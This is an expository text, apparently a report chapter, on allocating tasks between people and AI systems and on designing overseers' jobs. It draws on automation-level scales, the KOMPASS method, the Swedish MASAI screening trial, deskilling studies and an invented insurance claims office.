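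The list compared people with the machines of its day, and several of the advantages it gave people no longer hold. For example, software now finds patterns in medical images and searches large archives. An organisation that allocates tasks by comparing abilities would have to repeat the comparison whenever its supplier changes the model.

An up-to-date list would have other problems. Inagaki reports the criticism that Fitts's list is too general and contains no quantities. To use it, a designer needs data on how well people and machines do the particular task in its setting, and such data mostly don't exist. People's performance also varies, so someone who is better than the machine at the start of a shift may be worse after seven hours or when a queue is building up.

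Grote and colleagues point out a more serious problem. Comparing the abilities of people and machines leads to Bainbridge's dilemma, in which people have to supervise a machine that was given a task because they could not do it well enough themselves. In the claims office, the AI system might read the files because a handler cannot get through 40 pages quickly enough. If the handler must then check that reading, they still can't read the 40 pages, because the office has only 7.8 minutes of working time per claim (4,680 minutes divided by 600 claims).

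### Choosing a level of automation for each stage

Both rules assign each task entirely to a person or a machine. In 1978 Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank proposed a ten-level scale between those extremes. In Inagaki's simplified version, the person does everything at level 1. At levels 2 to 4 the computer offers options, narrows them down or suggests one. At level 5 it carries out its suggestion if the person approves, and at level 6 it does so unless the person objects within a limited time. From level 7 up it acts by itself and reports less and less to the person.

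Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), in *A Model for Types and Levels of Human Interaction with Automation*, added that one system can have different levels of automation at different stages of the work. They distinguished four stages: acquiring information, analysing it, selecting a decision and carrying it out. A committee of the US National Research Council applied this approach to air traffic control. It recommended high automation for gathering and analysing information, such as radar and weather data, but wanted human controllers to make most decisions. Pilots carry out these decisions and leave much of that work to the autopilot.

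This is an advance because it lets designers automate the tedious part of a job without automating the judgement. In the claims office, the system could read the documents at a high level of automation but only suggest a valuation. Managers can also use the scale to describe precisely what they are buying. A tool that sends the letter after a handler clicks "approve" is at level 5 for the decision. One that sends it after an hour unless someone objects is at level 6, and according to Inagaki, the person no longer has final authority at that level.

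However, a level of automation specifies who may act, not whether that person is able to judge. The stages also depend on each other. The misread date in the roof claim is an error in acquiring information, and the handler who decides two stages later has only that wrong date to go on. Highly automated information gathering can therefore leave a person making the decision in name only.

Designers sometimes withhold information for good reason. On some aircraft, the fire bell stays silent during take-off until the plane reaches a set height, such as 400 feet, because the pilots have more urgent things to do. Someone had to work out which information the pilots could do without at that moment, and an office needs to take the same care over what an AI-written summary leaves out.

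### Complementary allocation and the KOMPASS method

Complementary allocation means dividing tasks so that people and machines make up for each other's weaknesses and people keep control of the process. Designers still need to know what each is good at, but they use that knowledge to find a combination that can do something neither could do alone, rather than to choose the better of the two. According to the white paper *Mensch und KI gemeinsam besser* ("people and AI, better together") from FHNW, a Swiss university of applied sciences, people and AI reach decisions in quite different ways. Even experienced people struggle to consider many details systematically without occasionally missing one.

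KOMPASS is probably the most developed procedure for dividing tasks so that people and machines complement each other. Work psychologists at the Swiss Federal Institute of Technology in Zurich created it for automated factories, and its criteria go back to *Criteria for the complementary allocation of functions in automated work systems* (Grote, Weik and colleagues, 1995). The method assumes that people contribute their strengths, such as solving ill-defined problems, only if they have the competence and motivation to do so. Designers therefore have to consider people's whole jobs and the organisation around them as well as the interface.

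KOMPASS examines the work on three levels:

- Work system: whether a group has a reasonably complete piece of work and can deal with disturbances where they arise. The criteria include the group's independence from other units, its autonomy, whether its members can do each other's jobs, and whether its means of control match the problems it has to control. Superiors should look after the group's boundaries.
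- Individual task: whether each person has a meaningful job, with planning and decisions as well as execution, contact with others, variety, chances to learn, and some influence over working conditions and time.
- Human-machine system: whether the person can understand, predict and influence what the machine does.

An organisation can do well on one level and badly on another. A claims handler may see why the AI system proposed a refusal, but never hear from the appeals team whether such refusals hold up. That fault lies in the work system, so a better interface won't fix it. Grote and colleagues also stress that technology alone doesn't determine the person's task. Two insurers could buy the same product and end up with very different jobs for their handlers.

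The third level has four criteria, and designers can turn each into a question about a planned system.

Process transparency means that people can understand the process the machine is carrying out. Fischer, Brüngger and colleagues (2017) applied KOMPASS to Swiss railways in *Mensch-Maschine-Interaktion in der Verkehrssteuerung im Bahnbetrieb*. They ask what people need to know about the system to do their task well, and what feedback the technology and the organisation must give them. They add that understanding comes partly from actively working with the system, so a page of explanation next to each draft would meet this criterion only in part.

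Dynamic coupling is how tightly a machine ties people to its pace and procedure. In *Human-Centred Collaborative System Supporting JIT Delivery in Manufacturing*, Černetič and Blatnik (2005) ask whether people can choose when, where and how they do each step, and how much attention they give it. A claims handler has almost no such choice if they must clear drafts in the order they appear with a timer running, but a good deal if they can set an unusual claim aside until the roofer calls back.

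Decision authority is about who controls the process. Fischer and colleagues divide it into authority over information and authority over execution. For the first, they ask how much people should look for themselves and how much the system should select for them. For the second, they ask what decisions and interventions people need to be able to make. A handler who may reject any draft but can't open the original documents has authority over execution but not over information.

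Flexibility means that authority can move between person and machine. How freely it must be able to move depends on what people need to do their task well. Moving authority gives people practice and lets them regulate their own workload. The person can decide when the machine takes over, for example by switching on an assistant, or the machine can take over automatically when fixed criteria are met. If the machine takes over automatically, people must know when they will lose control, and when and why they can take it back.

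A KOMPASS project has four phases: the team organises the project, experts analyse the existing work, the team examines its own assumptions about how people and machines should share work, and the team derives requirements for the new system. The third phase is unusual, and it is useful because it reveals disagreements before the team writes a specification. For example, an engineer who sees people as a source of error and a supervisor who sees software as a threat will interpret the same criterion differently.

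Grote and colleagues acknowledge that KOMPASS helps designers balance the parts of one task but gives too little support for the connections between tasks. They therefore combined it with a Dutch method in which designers first divide the flow of work into largely independent streams, then give each stream its own means of control, and only then design the information systems. The claims office would need something similar, because its worst error starts in the reading task and causes harm in the cover check.

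### What applications of KOMPASS found

Fischer and colleagues worked for two years with two Swiss railway companies, SBB and BLS, on tools for train traffic controllers. Workshop participants wanted people to make the decisions and the system to carry them out and take over routine work. They also wanted people to be able to exercise their responsibility in practice, not only in theory. They worried that controllers would get worse at recognising conflicts between trains, trust the system too much or too little, and lose the courage to decide. They also worried that software would amplify weaknesses in the rulebook by applying it consistently.

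The researchers turned the criteria into 110 requirements: 66 about technology, 28 about people (mainly training) and 16 about organisation. A software supplier therefore could not meet about 40% of them. Staff then tried the spreadsheet of requirements on two current automation projects and found it specific enough and workable, but rather laborious to fill in. The trials tested whether railway staff could use the tool, but not whether the controllers made better decisions or kept their skills, or whether more trains ran on time.

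Černetič and Blatnik applied KOMPASS to an existing system at a Slovenian manufacturer of electricity meters. The system coordinated about 90 delivery requests a day for some 360 components. Among the human-machine criteria, available information scored highest (4) and flexible allocation lowest (2). They concluded that allocating tasks more flexibly had the greatest potential to improve the system.

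That conclusion calls for caution. The people who supplied the final ratings had developed and maintained the software, and did not depend on it for their daily work. The scores are also ambiguous. Each is a weight from 0 to 2 multiplied by a rating from 1 to 5, so a 2 can mean "very important and bad" or "important and acceptable", which call for quite different responses. It would be better to report the weight and the rating separately.

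Neither application involved a modern AI system whose developers can't fully trace how it reaches an output. For such systems, *Avoiding Black Box Problems by Assigning an Active Role to Humans* (Dettling, Hamouche and colleagues, 2026) proposes keeping the process transparent by dividing the work among many small AI units, called primitives, each with a purpose and way of working that people can easily grasp. People set goals and priorities and decide which units to use. To find suitable units, analysts break a job down into goals, tasks and subtasks. Starting with the smallest subtasks, they check whether each has a clear purpose, a traceable process and a manageable size.

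In railway control, "select the best rerouting strategy" fails this test because it bundles many actions and trade-offs, while "identify trains affected by the disruption at this location during this period" passes. In claims handling, "decide the claim" would fail and "compare the date of damage with the policy period" would pass. Small units would also make errors easier to locate. But a combination of clear units can still be unclear, and a handler who has to direct 30 of them may be no better off. Dettling and colleagues have not yet built or tested such a system.

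### The objection that automation transforms work

*MABA-MABA or Abracadabra?* (2002), by Sidney Dekker and David Woods, attacked the whole idea of dividing up tasks between people and machines. MABA-MABA is an old nickname for Fitts's list, short for "men are better at, machines are better at". Dekker and Woods argued that allocation methods assume a designer can move a task from a person to a machine and leave the rest of the work as it was. In practice the new machine creates new tasks, new knowledge to acquire and new ways to fail, and people adapt to it in ways that designers did not expect. Using a machine's strength therefore does not simply cancel out a human weakness. They extended this criticism to levels of automation, which still distribute the pieces of a job as if they were fixed. They thought designers should ask how people and machines can work well together.

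Before the claims office introduces the AI system, a handler builds up a decision from the documents. Afterwards, the handler looks for faults in a finished decision, which takes a different skill, even though both tasks are called "assessing the claim" in the procedure. Repair firms may also learn which wording on an invoice gets paid fastest. A table that assigned each step to a person or a machine would not show any of these changes.

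Only part of the objection applies to KOMPASS, because it doesn't assume a fixed set of human tasks and its criteria apply to the job people will have after the change. Someone assessing the claims office for process transparency would notice that handlers no longer read the invoices. In the railway workshops, people also tried to predict how work would change, but they had not yet worked with the finished system.

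Challenger, Clegg and Shepherd (2013), in *Function allocation in complex systems*, recommend making allocation an explicit stage early in a project and involving everyone from the people who commission a system to those who use it. The team should rely on evidence, discuss its choices in terms of risk, and work iteratively, for instance by playing through scenarios. This makes it more likely that, before the contract is signed, someone will ask what users will stop doing once they have the system, though it doesn't guarantee a correct answer.

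*Requirements for effective function allocation*, a critical review, notes that every division of tasks creates additional work, because the people and machines involved must then coordinate. It treats this coordination as work that designers must also allocate. However, it observes that many important properties of an allocation may appear only in detailed simulation or actual operation.

The two approaches therefore answer the objection that allocation treats work as interchangeable parts, but they can't fully answer the objection that nobody can foresee the new work. It is sensible to treat an allocation as a hypothesis and try it on real cases before making it permanent. Dekker and Woods's argument doesn't remove the need to decide who does what. Even an office that cares mainly about cooperation must decide whether the AI system may send a refusal without a person reading the file.

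### Moving tasks during the work

Unlike the fixed divisions discussed so far, dynamic allocation moves tasks between person and machine during the work. Pilots routinely work this way. They usually control both height and direction themselves during take-off, hand over height to the automation while climbing, often leave both to it in cruise, and may take one back for the landing. Inagaki points out that any fixed division of these two functions would be impractical.

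A system can decide when to move a task between a person and AI in several ways. It can react to a defined event, such as an engine failure. It can measure the person's workload or performance, for example through heart rate or reaction time. Or it can use a model to predict when the person will become overloaded. Events are the easiest to build in, but they only roughly indicate how busy a particular person is. Measurement fits the individual better, but many people dislike constant monitoring, and a drop in performance can be detected only after it has happened.

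It is harder to settle who should decide when to switch. In one laboratory experiment, people managed their resources more efficiently when they chose when to use automation. But in other experiments, leaving the choice to people appeared to work less well when workload changed suddenly, and tired people were less likely to switch on help they were supposed to use. Someone who badly needs help may have no attention left to arrange it. Inagaki analysed aborted take-offs mathematically, where pilots have only a second or two to react to an engine failure, and concluded that neither the pilot nor the computer should always have the final say.

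Moving tasks between people and machines can also cause problems. Very frequent switching disrupted people's performance in an experiment that alternated between manual and automatic control every 15, 30 or 60 seconds. A system that takes over under conditions people have misunderstood can surprise them. At worst, the person and the machine work against each other. Before an Airbus crashed at Nagoya in 1994, a pilot had accidentally put the autopilot into the mode for abandoning a landing. He then tried to descend without properly cancelling that mode. The autopilot countered his inputs as if they were a disturbance, and he pushed harder on the controls.

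Most of this evidence comes from aviation and from laboratory tasks in which seconds matter. A claims office rarely has to act that fast, so there is much less reason to let the computer decide when to shift work between people and itself. But if a storm brings in 1,000 claims in a day, leaving under five minutes for each, managers may want to let the AI system settle larger claims than usual. They would then rely on it most when the claims are least like the normal ones. The office should at least agree on a rule for such days while the workload is normal, tell every handler when it applies, and name the person who ends it.

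An organization should also check whether its rules for dividing tasks can all be followed at the same time. *Designing sociotechnical systems* (2015) presents a method for this, illustrated with an electric bicycle. Designers link each situation to the functions it requires and each function to the people or machines that can perform it, then look for allocations that become impossible when situations combine. Suppose that senior handlers must countersign every large payment and also take over the telephones during storms. Each rule works by itself, but on the day of a big storm the same few people have to do both.

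### Three allocations for the claims office

The invented insurer is considering three ways to divide the work. In the first, the AI system decides every claim and a handler signs each decision. In the second, the system settles simple claims by itself and handlers decide the rest. In the third, a handler judges each claim before seeing any AI output, and the system then checks the result. The table compares the three options on the four KOMPASS criteria.

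| | AI decides, person signs | AI settles simple claims, people decide the rest | Person judges first, AI checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Process transparency | Low: handlers see a result and a summary | High for the claims people decide, none for the others | High: handlers have read the file themselves |
| Dynamic coupling | Tight: the queue of drafts sets order and pace | Loose for the claims people decide | Loose until the check, which may send a handler back to the file |
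| Decision authority | Complete on paper, but the AI system selects the information | Complete for some claims, none for the others | Complete, including over what to read |
| Flexibility | Low, unless handlers can take over a claim before the draft exists | Moderate, if handlers can change which claims count as simple | Moderate, if handlers can choose which claims need the check |

Signing every draft does worst on the criteria, although it looks like the most cautious choice because a person approves each decision. It could also increase errors. If handlers catch 70% of the 24 wrong drafts, they remove about 17 errors a day. If they also wrongly change 5% of the 576 sound drafts, they add about 29. The office would then send out about 36 wrong decisions a day, compared with 24 without any review. The added errors may be less serious than the ones removed, but managers can't assume that.

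Letting the AI system settle simple claims gives handlers more time for the harder ones. Suppose 400 of the 600 claims are simple, with 4 wrong drafts among them, and the other 200 are harder, with 20 wrong drafts. Handlers would then have 23.4 minutes for each harder claim instead of 7.8. The overall result beats unreviewed AI only if handlers, deciding by themselves, get fewer than 20 of the 200 wrong. The insurer can check this using the error rates it recorded before introducing the system.

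This allocation depends on what "simple" means. The roof claim with the misread date would have looked simple. If the AI system sorts the claims, it may well let its own mistake through. Sorting by consequences would be safer, with the system able to pay small claims but never refuse one. The 4 wrong payments would still go out unseen, which makes sample checks of accepted claims even more important. The allocation must also specify who is accountable for decisions that no person made.

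Judging first is best for the handler's understanding and gives the customer two fairly independent opinions, but it is slow. If an unaided judgement takes 12 minutes on average, 600 claims a day take 7,200 minutes. The 12 handlers have 4,680 minutes between them, so the office would need 19 handlers.

The second and third allocations work better together. Small payments can go out automatically, and people can judge the other 200 claims before the AI system checks them. Even at 15 minutes each, those claims take 3,000 minutes, which leaves 1,680 for resolving disagreements between handler and system, sampling the automatic payments and calling roofers. On these invented figures, the insurer should try this combination first. It would still have to turn the handlers' share into a coherent job, which it could do with a separate three-step method of role design.

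### A tested allocation: breast screening in Sweden

Measured results from real workplaces are scarce. *Advancing Human-Machine Teaming* (Chen, Yoon and colleagues, 2025) lists role allocation among the field's main challenges and notes that an earlier review of 76 studies of people working with autonomous systems found mostly laboratory research. One exception is the MASAI trial in Sweden, which compared two ways of organising the reading of mammograms in a regular screening programme.

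Standard practice there is double reading, in which two radiologists assess every woman's images. In the AI-supported group, an AI system first gave each examination a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read the images with scores from 1 to 9, and two read those with a score of 10. The radiologists could see the score, and the system also marked suspicious areas in higher-risk images. The score therefore determined how many radiologists read each examination, but a person read every one, and radiologists decided which women to call back.

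Between April 2021 and December 2022, the researchers randomly assigned more than 105,000 women to one of the two arrangements. Lång, Josefsson and colleagues published an early safety analysis in 2023. Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues (2025) reported on workload and detection for the whole group in *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancers detected in the Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence trial*. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026) followed with *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double reading*. An interval cancer is one diagnosed between a clear screening result and the next scheduled screening. Readers missed some of these cancers at screening, so the number of interval cancers is a good test of whether less reading has made screening less safe.

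| | AI-supported reading | Standard double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 (6.4 per 1,000) | 262 (5.0 per 1,000) |
| Interval cancers within two years | 82 (1.55 per 1,000) | 93 (1.76 per 1,000) |
| Sensitivity (share of all these cancers found at screening) | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity (share of women without cancer who got a clear result) | 98.5% | 98.5% |

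Radiologists in the AI-supported group did 44% fewer readings and found 29% more cancers. The main purpose of the trial was to establish that the new arrangement did not increase interval cancers by more than 20%, a limit set in advance. The rate was 12% lower, with statistical uncertainty ranging from 35% lower to 18% higher. Because this whole range is below the limit, the trial shows that AI-supported reading was not much worse on this measure, but not that it was better. The AI-supported group also had fewer invasive, large and aggressive interval cancers, though the numbers are small.

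The higher sensitivity needs careful interpretation, because AI-supported screening found 76 more cancers but was followed by only 11 fewer interval cancers. Some of the additional cancers would probably have appeared after more than two years, so finding them early may have helped. Others might never have caused harm. Later screening rounds should help to distinguish the two groups. The trial has not measured whether fewer women die.

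MASAI is strong evidence that an organisation can substantially reduce human work without a loss of safety if it concentrates people's attention where the risk is higher and keeps at least one qualified person on every case. It is not evidence for removing the last human reader. The trial did not compare this allocation with other ways of using the same AI system, such as having radiologists judge first. Radiologists also saw scores and marks as well as receiving a different mix of images, so it is unclear from the trial how much of the gain came from the division of work and how much from the scores and marks.

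The trial counted how many readings radiologists did, but did not measure how long they took. It used one AI product in one part of Sweden. Women there with suspicious images have further tests that show fairly reliably whether the reader was right, whereas an insurer has no such test for most of its claims. The results also do not show how often radiologists recognised and overruled a wrong score, or how ten years of reading with the score in view affects a radiologist's skill. Most of the readers in the trial had presumably learned their profession without it.

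## Designing a job that keeps the overseer skilled and attentive

Once the tasks are divided, a person has to do the overseer's share every day, perhaps for years. Suppose the invented insurer chose the first of its three options and had handlers review every draft. Each of the 12 handlers would see 50 drafts a day, 2 of them materially wrong. A handler who approved every draft without a close look would be right 48 times out of 50 and would rarely hear about the other two. If the supplier then cut the error rate to a tenth of that level, a handler would meet about one wrong draft a week. Customers would benefit, but handlers would get even less practice at spotting the remaining errors.

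### Attention and awareness

Bainbridge's half-hour limit on effective attention applies to people watching a source on which very little happens. It doesn't apply directly to a handler working through drafts, who has more to do. But after weeks in which nearly every draft was sound, a handler may read every line without expecting to find errors, and an observer would have trouble telling this from a real search for them.

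People who only check can also lose track of the situation they are supposed to judge. Mica Endsley and Esin Kiris tested this in 1995, in *The Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problem and Level of Control in Automation*. Participants made navigation decisions with the help of an expert system, which then failed. People who had left the decisions to the system understood the situation less well than people who had kept more control, and they took longer to decide after it failed. Endsley and Kiris thought the most likely cause was the shift from actively working with information to passively receiving it. A short laboratory task like this can show that people lose awareness within a session, but not how years of such work affect their skills.

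Onnasch, Wickens and colleagues (2014) later pooled experiments of this kind in *Human Performance Consequences of Stages and Levels of Automation*. With more automation, people performed better and had less work while the system functioned, but they performed worse when it failed. This harm seemed most likely when automation moved from analysing information to selecting the action. In the claims office, that is the difference between a system that lays out the dates and figures in a file and one that drafts the refusal. The experiments predate current AI and can't show at what point the harm would begin in an office, where people usually have time to look things up. But they give the insurer a reason to test a version of its system that stops before the decision.

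### Whether experts lose skill

Deskilling means losing a skill, or failing to acquire it, because a machine now does the task. The best-known evidence that AI causes it in experienced professionals comes from a colonoscopy study by Budzyń and colleagues (2025), which the gastroenterologist Zhou reviewed in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy* (2025). In a colonoscopy, doctors examine the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer.

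Four Polish centres introduced an AI tool for detecting polyps in late 2021 as part of a trial. After that, doctors did some colonoscopies with the tool and some without it, depending on the date. Budzyń and colleagues compared 795 colonoscopies from the three months before the tool arrived with 648 done without AI in the three months after. The share in which doctors found at least one adenoma fell from 28.4% to 22.4%, a drop of 6 percentage points, with an uncertainty range of 1.6 to 10.5. All 19 doctors had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies, and they averaged 28 years of experience. The number of advanced adenomas they found per colonoscopy did not change, though these are rare enough that a study of this size could easily miss a difference.

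The study had no comparison group of doctors who never used AI, so something else that changed over those months, such as the season or the mix of patients, could have caused the drop. The later group included more men, but doctors find adenomas more often in men, so that difference should have raised the rate. Zhou still considers differences between the two patient groups a major concern, because adjusting for the known ones probably did not remove them all. The study also did not report how long doctors spent inspecting the bowel, which could affect how much they find, and it included too few examinations to show whether all 19 doctors got worse or only a few.

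Even if AI did cause the drop, doctors who had got used to a tool that pointed out polyps may have searched less actively on the days without it, rather than lost skill. Three months is a short time to lose an ability built up over 28 years. Zhou also mentions an eye-tracking study in which people's gaze travelled a shorter distance when AI was marking polyps, which fits this explanation but does not prove it.

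A Norwegian trial reported in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) tested what happens after an AI tool is removed. The researchers followed 13 doctors before, during and after its use, and counted the examinations in which the doctor found at least one polyp of 5 millimetres or more.

| | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
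|---|---|---|---|
| 6 experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| 7 inexperienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

The tool helped the inexperienced doctors while they had it. After it was removed, neither group performed significantly differently from its starting level. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the Polish doctors did worse because they were still using AI on other patients, and that the decline may disappear once the tool is gone.

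The Norwegian trial can't rule out a modest loss of skill. For the experienced doctors, the odds of finding a polyp after AI could have been anything from 24% lower to 12% higher than before. All doctors went through the phases in the same order, so by the end the inexperienced ones had more than a year of extra practice, which could hide a loss. Three of them did 25 or fewer examinations in the last phase. The trial also used a different AI product and a cruder measure, since doctors estimated polyp size by eye.

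*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, found direct evidence of deskilling in only one study, the Polish one. It is reasonable to tell an employer that experts may perform worse without AI during a period when they routinely use it. Saying that AI makes experts lose their skills would be premature with so little evidence, and nobody has followed experts long enough to know the effects after ten years.

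### Whether learners acquire the skill

The evidence is stronger for people who are still learning, because researchers have randomly assigned them to work with or without AI. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) gave 52 programmers two tasks that required an unfamiliar library (a collection of ready-made code). Half were allowed to use an AI assistant that could write the complete solution. Everyone was told to work as fast as possible, with a limit of 35 minutes, and then took a quiz without AI.

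In Shen and Tamkin's study, the group with AI was not significantly faster than the group without it and scored 17% lower on a quiz. The quiz tested whether people could find faults in code, read it and understand the ideas behind it, which are roughly the skills needed to oversee AI-written code. Shen and Tamkin attribute the higher scores of the group without AI to running into errors and resolving them independently. An AI assistant that prevents learners from making mistakes may therefore also reduce how much they learn.

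How people used the assistant seemed to matter a great deal. Shen and Tamkin identified six patterns of use from the screen recordings. In three, people had the assistant write or debug the code, and average quiz scores ranged from 24% to 39%. In the other three, people asked about concepts or had the assistant explain its code, and the averages ranged from 65% to 86%. But participants chose their own way of working, so people who were already better learners may have been more likely to ask for explanations. Each average also covers only a few people, because about 26 participants were split among the six patterns.

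Other experiments have produced conflicting results on how AI assistance affects unaided performance overall. In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (2026), 168 people worked on reading comprehension, some of them with AI. After the AI was removed, those who had used it solved 76% of the problems, compared with 89% for the others. By contrast, *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) describes an experiment by Contractor and Reyes with 211 people in which access to an assistant raised unaided test scores, and most of the gain remained a week later. The gains were concentrated among people who used the assistant to explain concepts. Those who had it generate text lost their gains once they no longer had access to it.

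If the difference comes from how people use AI, changing how they use it should change what they learn. Maier, Schwabe and colleagues (2026), in *Designing Against Deskilling*, tested this with 704 people who practised fractions. Their assistant gave hints by default and complete answers only on request. Between exercises, some participants saw how much help they had asked for and what this meant for their learning. This feedback roughly halved the odds that they would request a complete answer and raised their odds of success on a later test without AI by about 50%. Other participants earned 10 points for a correct answer they had worked out with no AI or only general guidance, and 1 point if they had asked for the complete answer. Maier and colleagues found no evidence that these points made a difference.

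The researchers assigned the feedback at random, so this result is stronger evidence than the six patterns are that the way people work affects how much they learn. The feedback may also have helped by making people think harder about fractions. None of these experiments shows whether someone becomes a worse claims handler after two years, and a quiz taken minutes after a task is a weak measure of professional judgement. Still, a trainee who mainly approves drafts would spend the day working in roughly the way that was associated with poor learning in these experiments.

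### Designing the role before the interface

Zinsli, Kalt and colleagues (2026) argue in *Augmented Cognition Requires a Psychologically Sound Human Role* that good interface design can't fix a role that people are unable to perform. Their method therefore leaves the interface until last, whereas software teams tend to respond to missed errors by improving the screen, for example by adding a warning or a confidence score. A team of experienced workers, human factors specialists and AI experts goes through three steps.

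The team first describes the present task by observing and interviewing experienced people and breaking the task into subtasks. For each subtask, it records the objective, what people actually do, whom they work with, what they need to know and how they learn it. The last two are easy to leave out of a process map, but the team needs them to identify which sources of learning to protect.

In the second step, the team designs the human role. For each subtask, it lists AI functions that would support the person and, separately, those that would replace them. It then describes the role left for the person in each case and rates it. If the rating is poor, the team changes the AI functions and rates the role again. Zinsli and colleagues provide anchors, short descriptions of what each rating means, for two criteria.

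| | Low | Medium | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | The person rarely applies the knowledge that the subtask requires | The person applies it occasionally and at irregular intervals | The person applies it continuously and so refreshes it regularly |
| Learning | The person gains hardly any concrete experience | The person gains experience and forms ideas, but rarely gets to test them | The person gains experience, reflects on it, works out improvements and can test them |

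The team moves on to the third step, designing the collaboration, only when the role is acceptable. It draws each subtask as a storyboard frame showing what the person enters and what the AI system returns, and revises the drawings in workshops.

Zinsli and colleagues illustrate the method with a fictitious company that plans heating and ventilation systems. Preparing a quotation takes its planners a lot of time, and there are too many old quotations for anyone to use the information in them. Two of the subtasks are analysing the project data and planning the system. To analyse the data, a planner collects information about the building and earlier projects, looks for patterns and risks, and defines what the new system must do.

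Suppose the company automates this analysis, so that the AI system collects the data, identifies the patterns and writes the requirements, and the planner reviews them. The planner is still formally in charge but now rarely uses their knowledge of how to interpret a building's data, so the role rates low on the knowledge criterion. They also learn less, because reading the system's conclusions gives them little experience. After a while, they may not understand enough to tell whether the requirements are right. The next subtask suffers too, because planners learned much of what they know about designing systems by studying the data from earlier ones.

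For the planning subtask, Zinsli and colleagues instead propose that the planner develop several possible systems and form a hypothesis about each, for instance that a heat pump would suit the building. The AI system then supplies evidence for and against each hypothesis. The planner weighs the evidence, chooses a system, and checks with calculations and an expert colleague that it will work. This design follows what Tim Miller called "evaluative AI" in 2023. It passes because the planner has to use their knowledge before the AI system contributes anything, and then finds out what they overlooked.

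In the final design, the planner gets no AI support for analysing the data. This protects the planner's knowledge but leaves part of the company's original problem unsolved, because the old quotations still go unread. A less drastic option would be a search tool that finds the five most similar past projects for the planner to interpret. The team would have to rate that role too, because planners may come across useful surprises when they search through old projects themselves.

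The same test applies to the arrangement that looked best for the invented claims office, in which small payments go out automatically and handlers judge the other 200 claims before the AI system checks them. Handlers would use their knowledge all day, so the arrangement would score high on that criterion. It would score only medium on learning unless handlers also hear how their decisions fared on appeal. Trainees would also lose the small claims they used to learn on, because the office has now automated them.

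Zinsli and colleagues have not shown that highly rated roles lead to fewer errors. Their example is invented, and two raters could disagree about what "occasionally" means. The method is probably most useful for making a team write down what the person will no longer do.

### Whether people can supervise AI at all

Zinsli and colleagues make a much stronger claim than their method requires. They write that supervising an AI system "exceeds human capabilities" when the system processes more data than a person can and uses a model the person doesn't understand. They conclude that people are unsuited to supervising AI, or to evaluating its recommendations and bearing responsibility for them. They add that progress makes this worse, because language models' mistakes go from obvious to subtle as the models become more powerful.

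Gaube and colleagues are more hopeful, and treat oversight as something an organisation can design well or badly. On that view, an overseer doesn't need to follow the system's reasoning. The handler in the roof claim doesn't know how the AI system reads an invoice, but could see within seconds that the invoice date is not the date of the storm. Checking a result is sometimes much easier than producing it, provided the overseer has something independent to check it against.

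Zinsli and colleagues' own solution also depends on this ability. Their planner has to evaluate the pros and cons that the AI system supplies, some of which may be wrong. The planner is in a better position than someone who merely approves a finished plan, but still has to judge AI output. The claim is therefore too broad. It is convincing for people who see only the system's conclusion and have no other information.

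The point about progress is also only half right. In the claims office, about 7 of the 24 wrong drafts a day now get past the handlers. Suppose a better model makes only 6 errors, but they are so subtle that handlers catch just 30%. About 4 would get through, so customers would be better off even though the handlers had become worse at finding errors. But if handlers still wrongly changed 5% of the 594 sound drafts, they would add about 30 errors while removing 2. The insurer would then do better to have them review samples, unusual claims and complaints instead of every draft.

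The MASAI trial of breast screening fits both views. Its radiologists worked well alongside a system whose reasoning they couldn't follow, but they also read the images themselves, the kind of active role that Zinsli and colleagues recommend.

### Meaning, variety and feedback

An overseer who has the necessary knowledge may still not use it if the work is dull or seems pointless. Work-design researchers study this problem, and according to their best-known theory, the Job Characteristics Model of 1976, people are motivated by work that uses a variety of skills, forms a recognisable whole, matters to others, gives them some autonomy and shows them how well they are doing.

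*Applying Job Design Criteria for Effective Human-AI Collaboration* (Hamouche, Dettling and Wäfler, 2025) turns this model and a later extension of it into rating anchors for work with AI. For example, a job rates low on variety if people mainly monitor the AI system, carry out its instructions or choose among its options. It rates low on information processing if they receive finished conclusions, and high if they receive structured data and interpret it themselves. A job can be too hard as well as too easy, so the lowest rating for complexity covers both passive monitoring and output that is too complex to interpret.

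One anchor is questionable for oversight. A job rates high on feedback if the AI system gives people clear and prompt feedback on their performance. An overseer's task is to notice when that system is wrong, so its feedback is a poor guide to how well they are doing. A claims handler whose feedback from the system showed that they disagreed with it too often might learn to stop finding errors. Feedback from appeals, repair firms and second opinions is slower but much more useful.

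Both sets of anchors come from AI4REALNET, a European project on AI for electricity networks, railways and air traffic control. People have traditionally run these systems themselves, and the project aims to keep them active while AI supports their decisions and learning. Neither paper reports results from a control room. Hamouche and colleagues call their anchors conceptual and say they still need testing, and Zinsli and colleagues are still developing and evaluating their method within the project. An organisation can use the anchors as a checklist, but a good score does not prove that its controllers will notice a failure.

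Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025), in *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, let people try the overseer's job before asking them to design it. Twelve psychologists and computer scientists with grading experience took part, in four groups of three that each met for two two-hour sessions. In the first session, participants had 20 minutes to check how an AI system had graded 82 student answers, less than 15 seconds per answer. They then discussed what they had done and what they had needed. In the second session, they built a paper model of a better interface.

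In all four groups, most people began by grading every answer themselves and comparing the result with the AI system's, but soon realised they didn't have time. Some felt useless, bored or tired. One participant concentrated on answers with full marks, which seemed efficient but felt bad because they could only take points away from students. Another in the same group looked for students whom the system had wrongly failed, and had a better experience. Both had the same tests and AI system, so the purpose people gave to the task seems to have affected how they felt about it.

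Faas and colleagues identified four needs from the discussions: a clear role, an understanding of what the AI system is good and bad at, a meaningful contribution, and contact with other people. To meet these needs, all the groups' designs sorted or grouped the answers so that overseers could concentrate on the important ones. Two groups left out the button for accepting or rejecting each answer, because it tempted people to grade everything again. One of these two also added a "Board of Shame" where overseers could share strange answers with colleagues, which would also spread knowledge of unusual cases.

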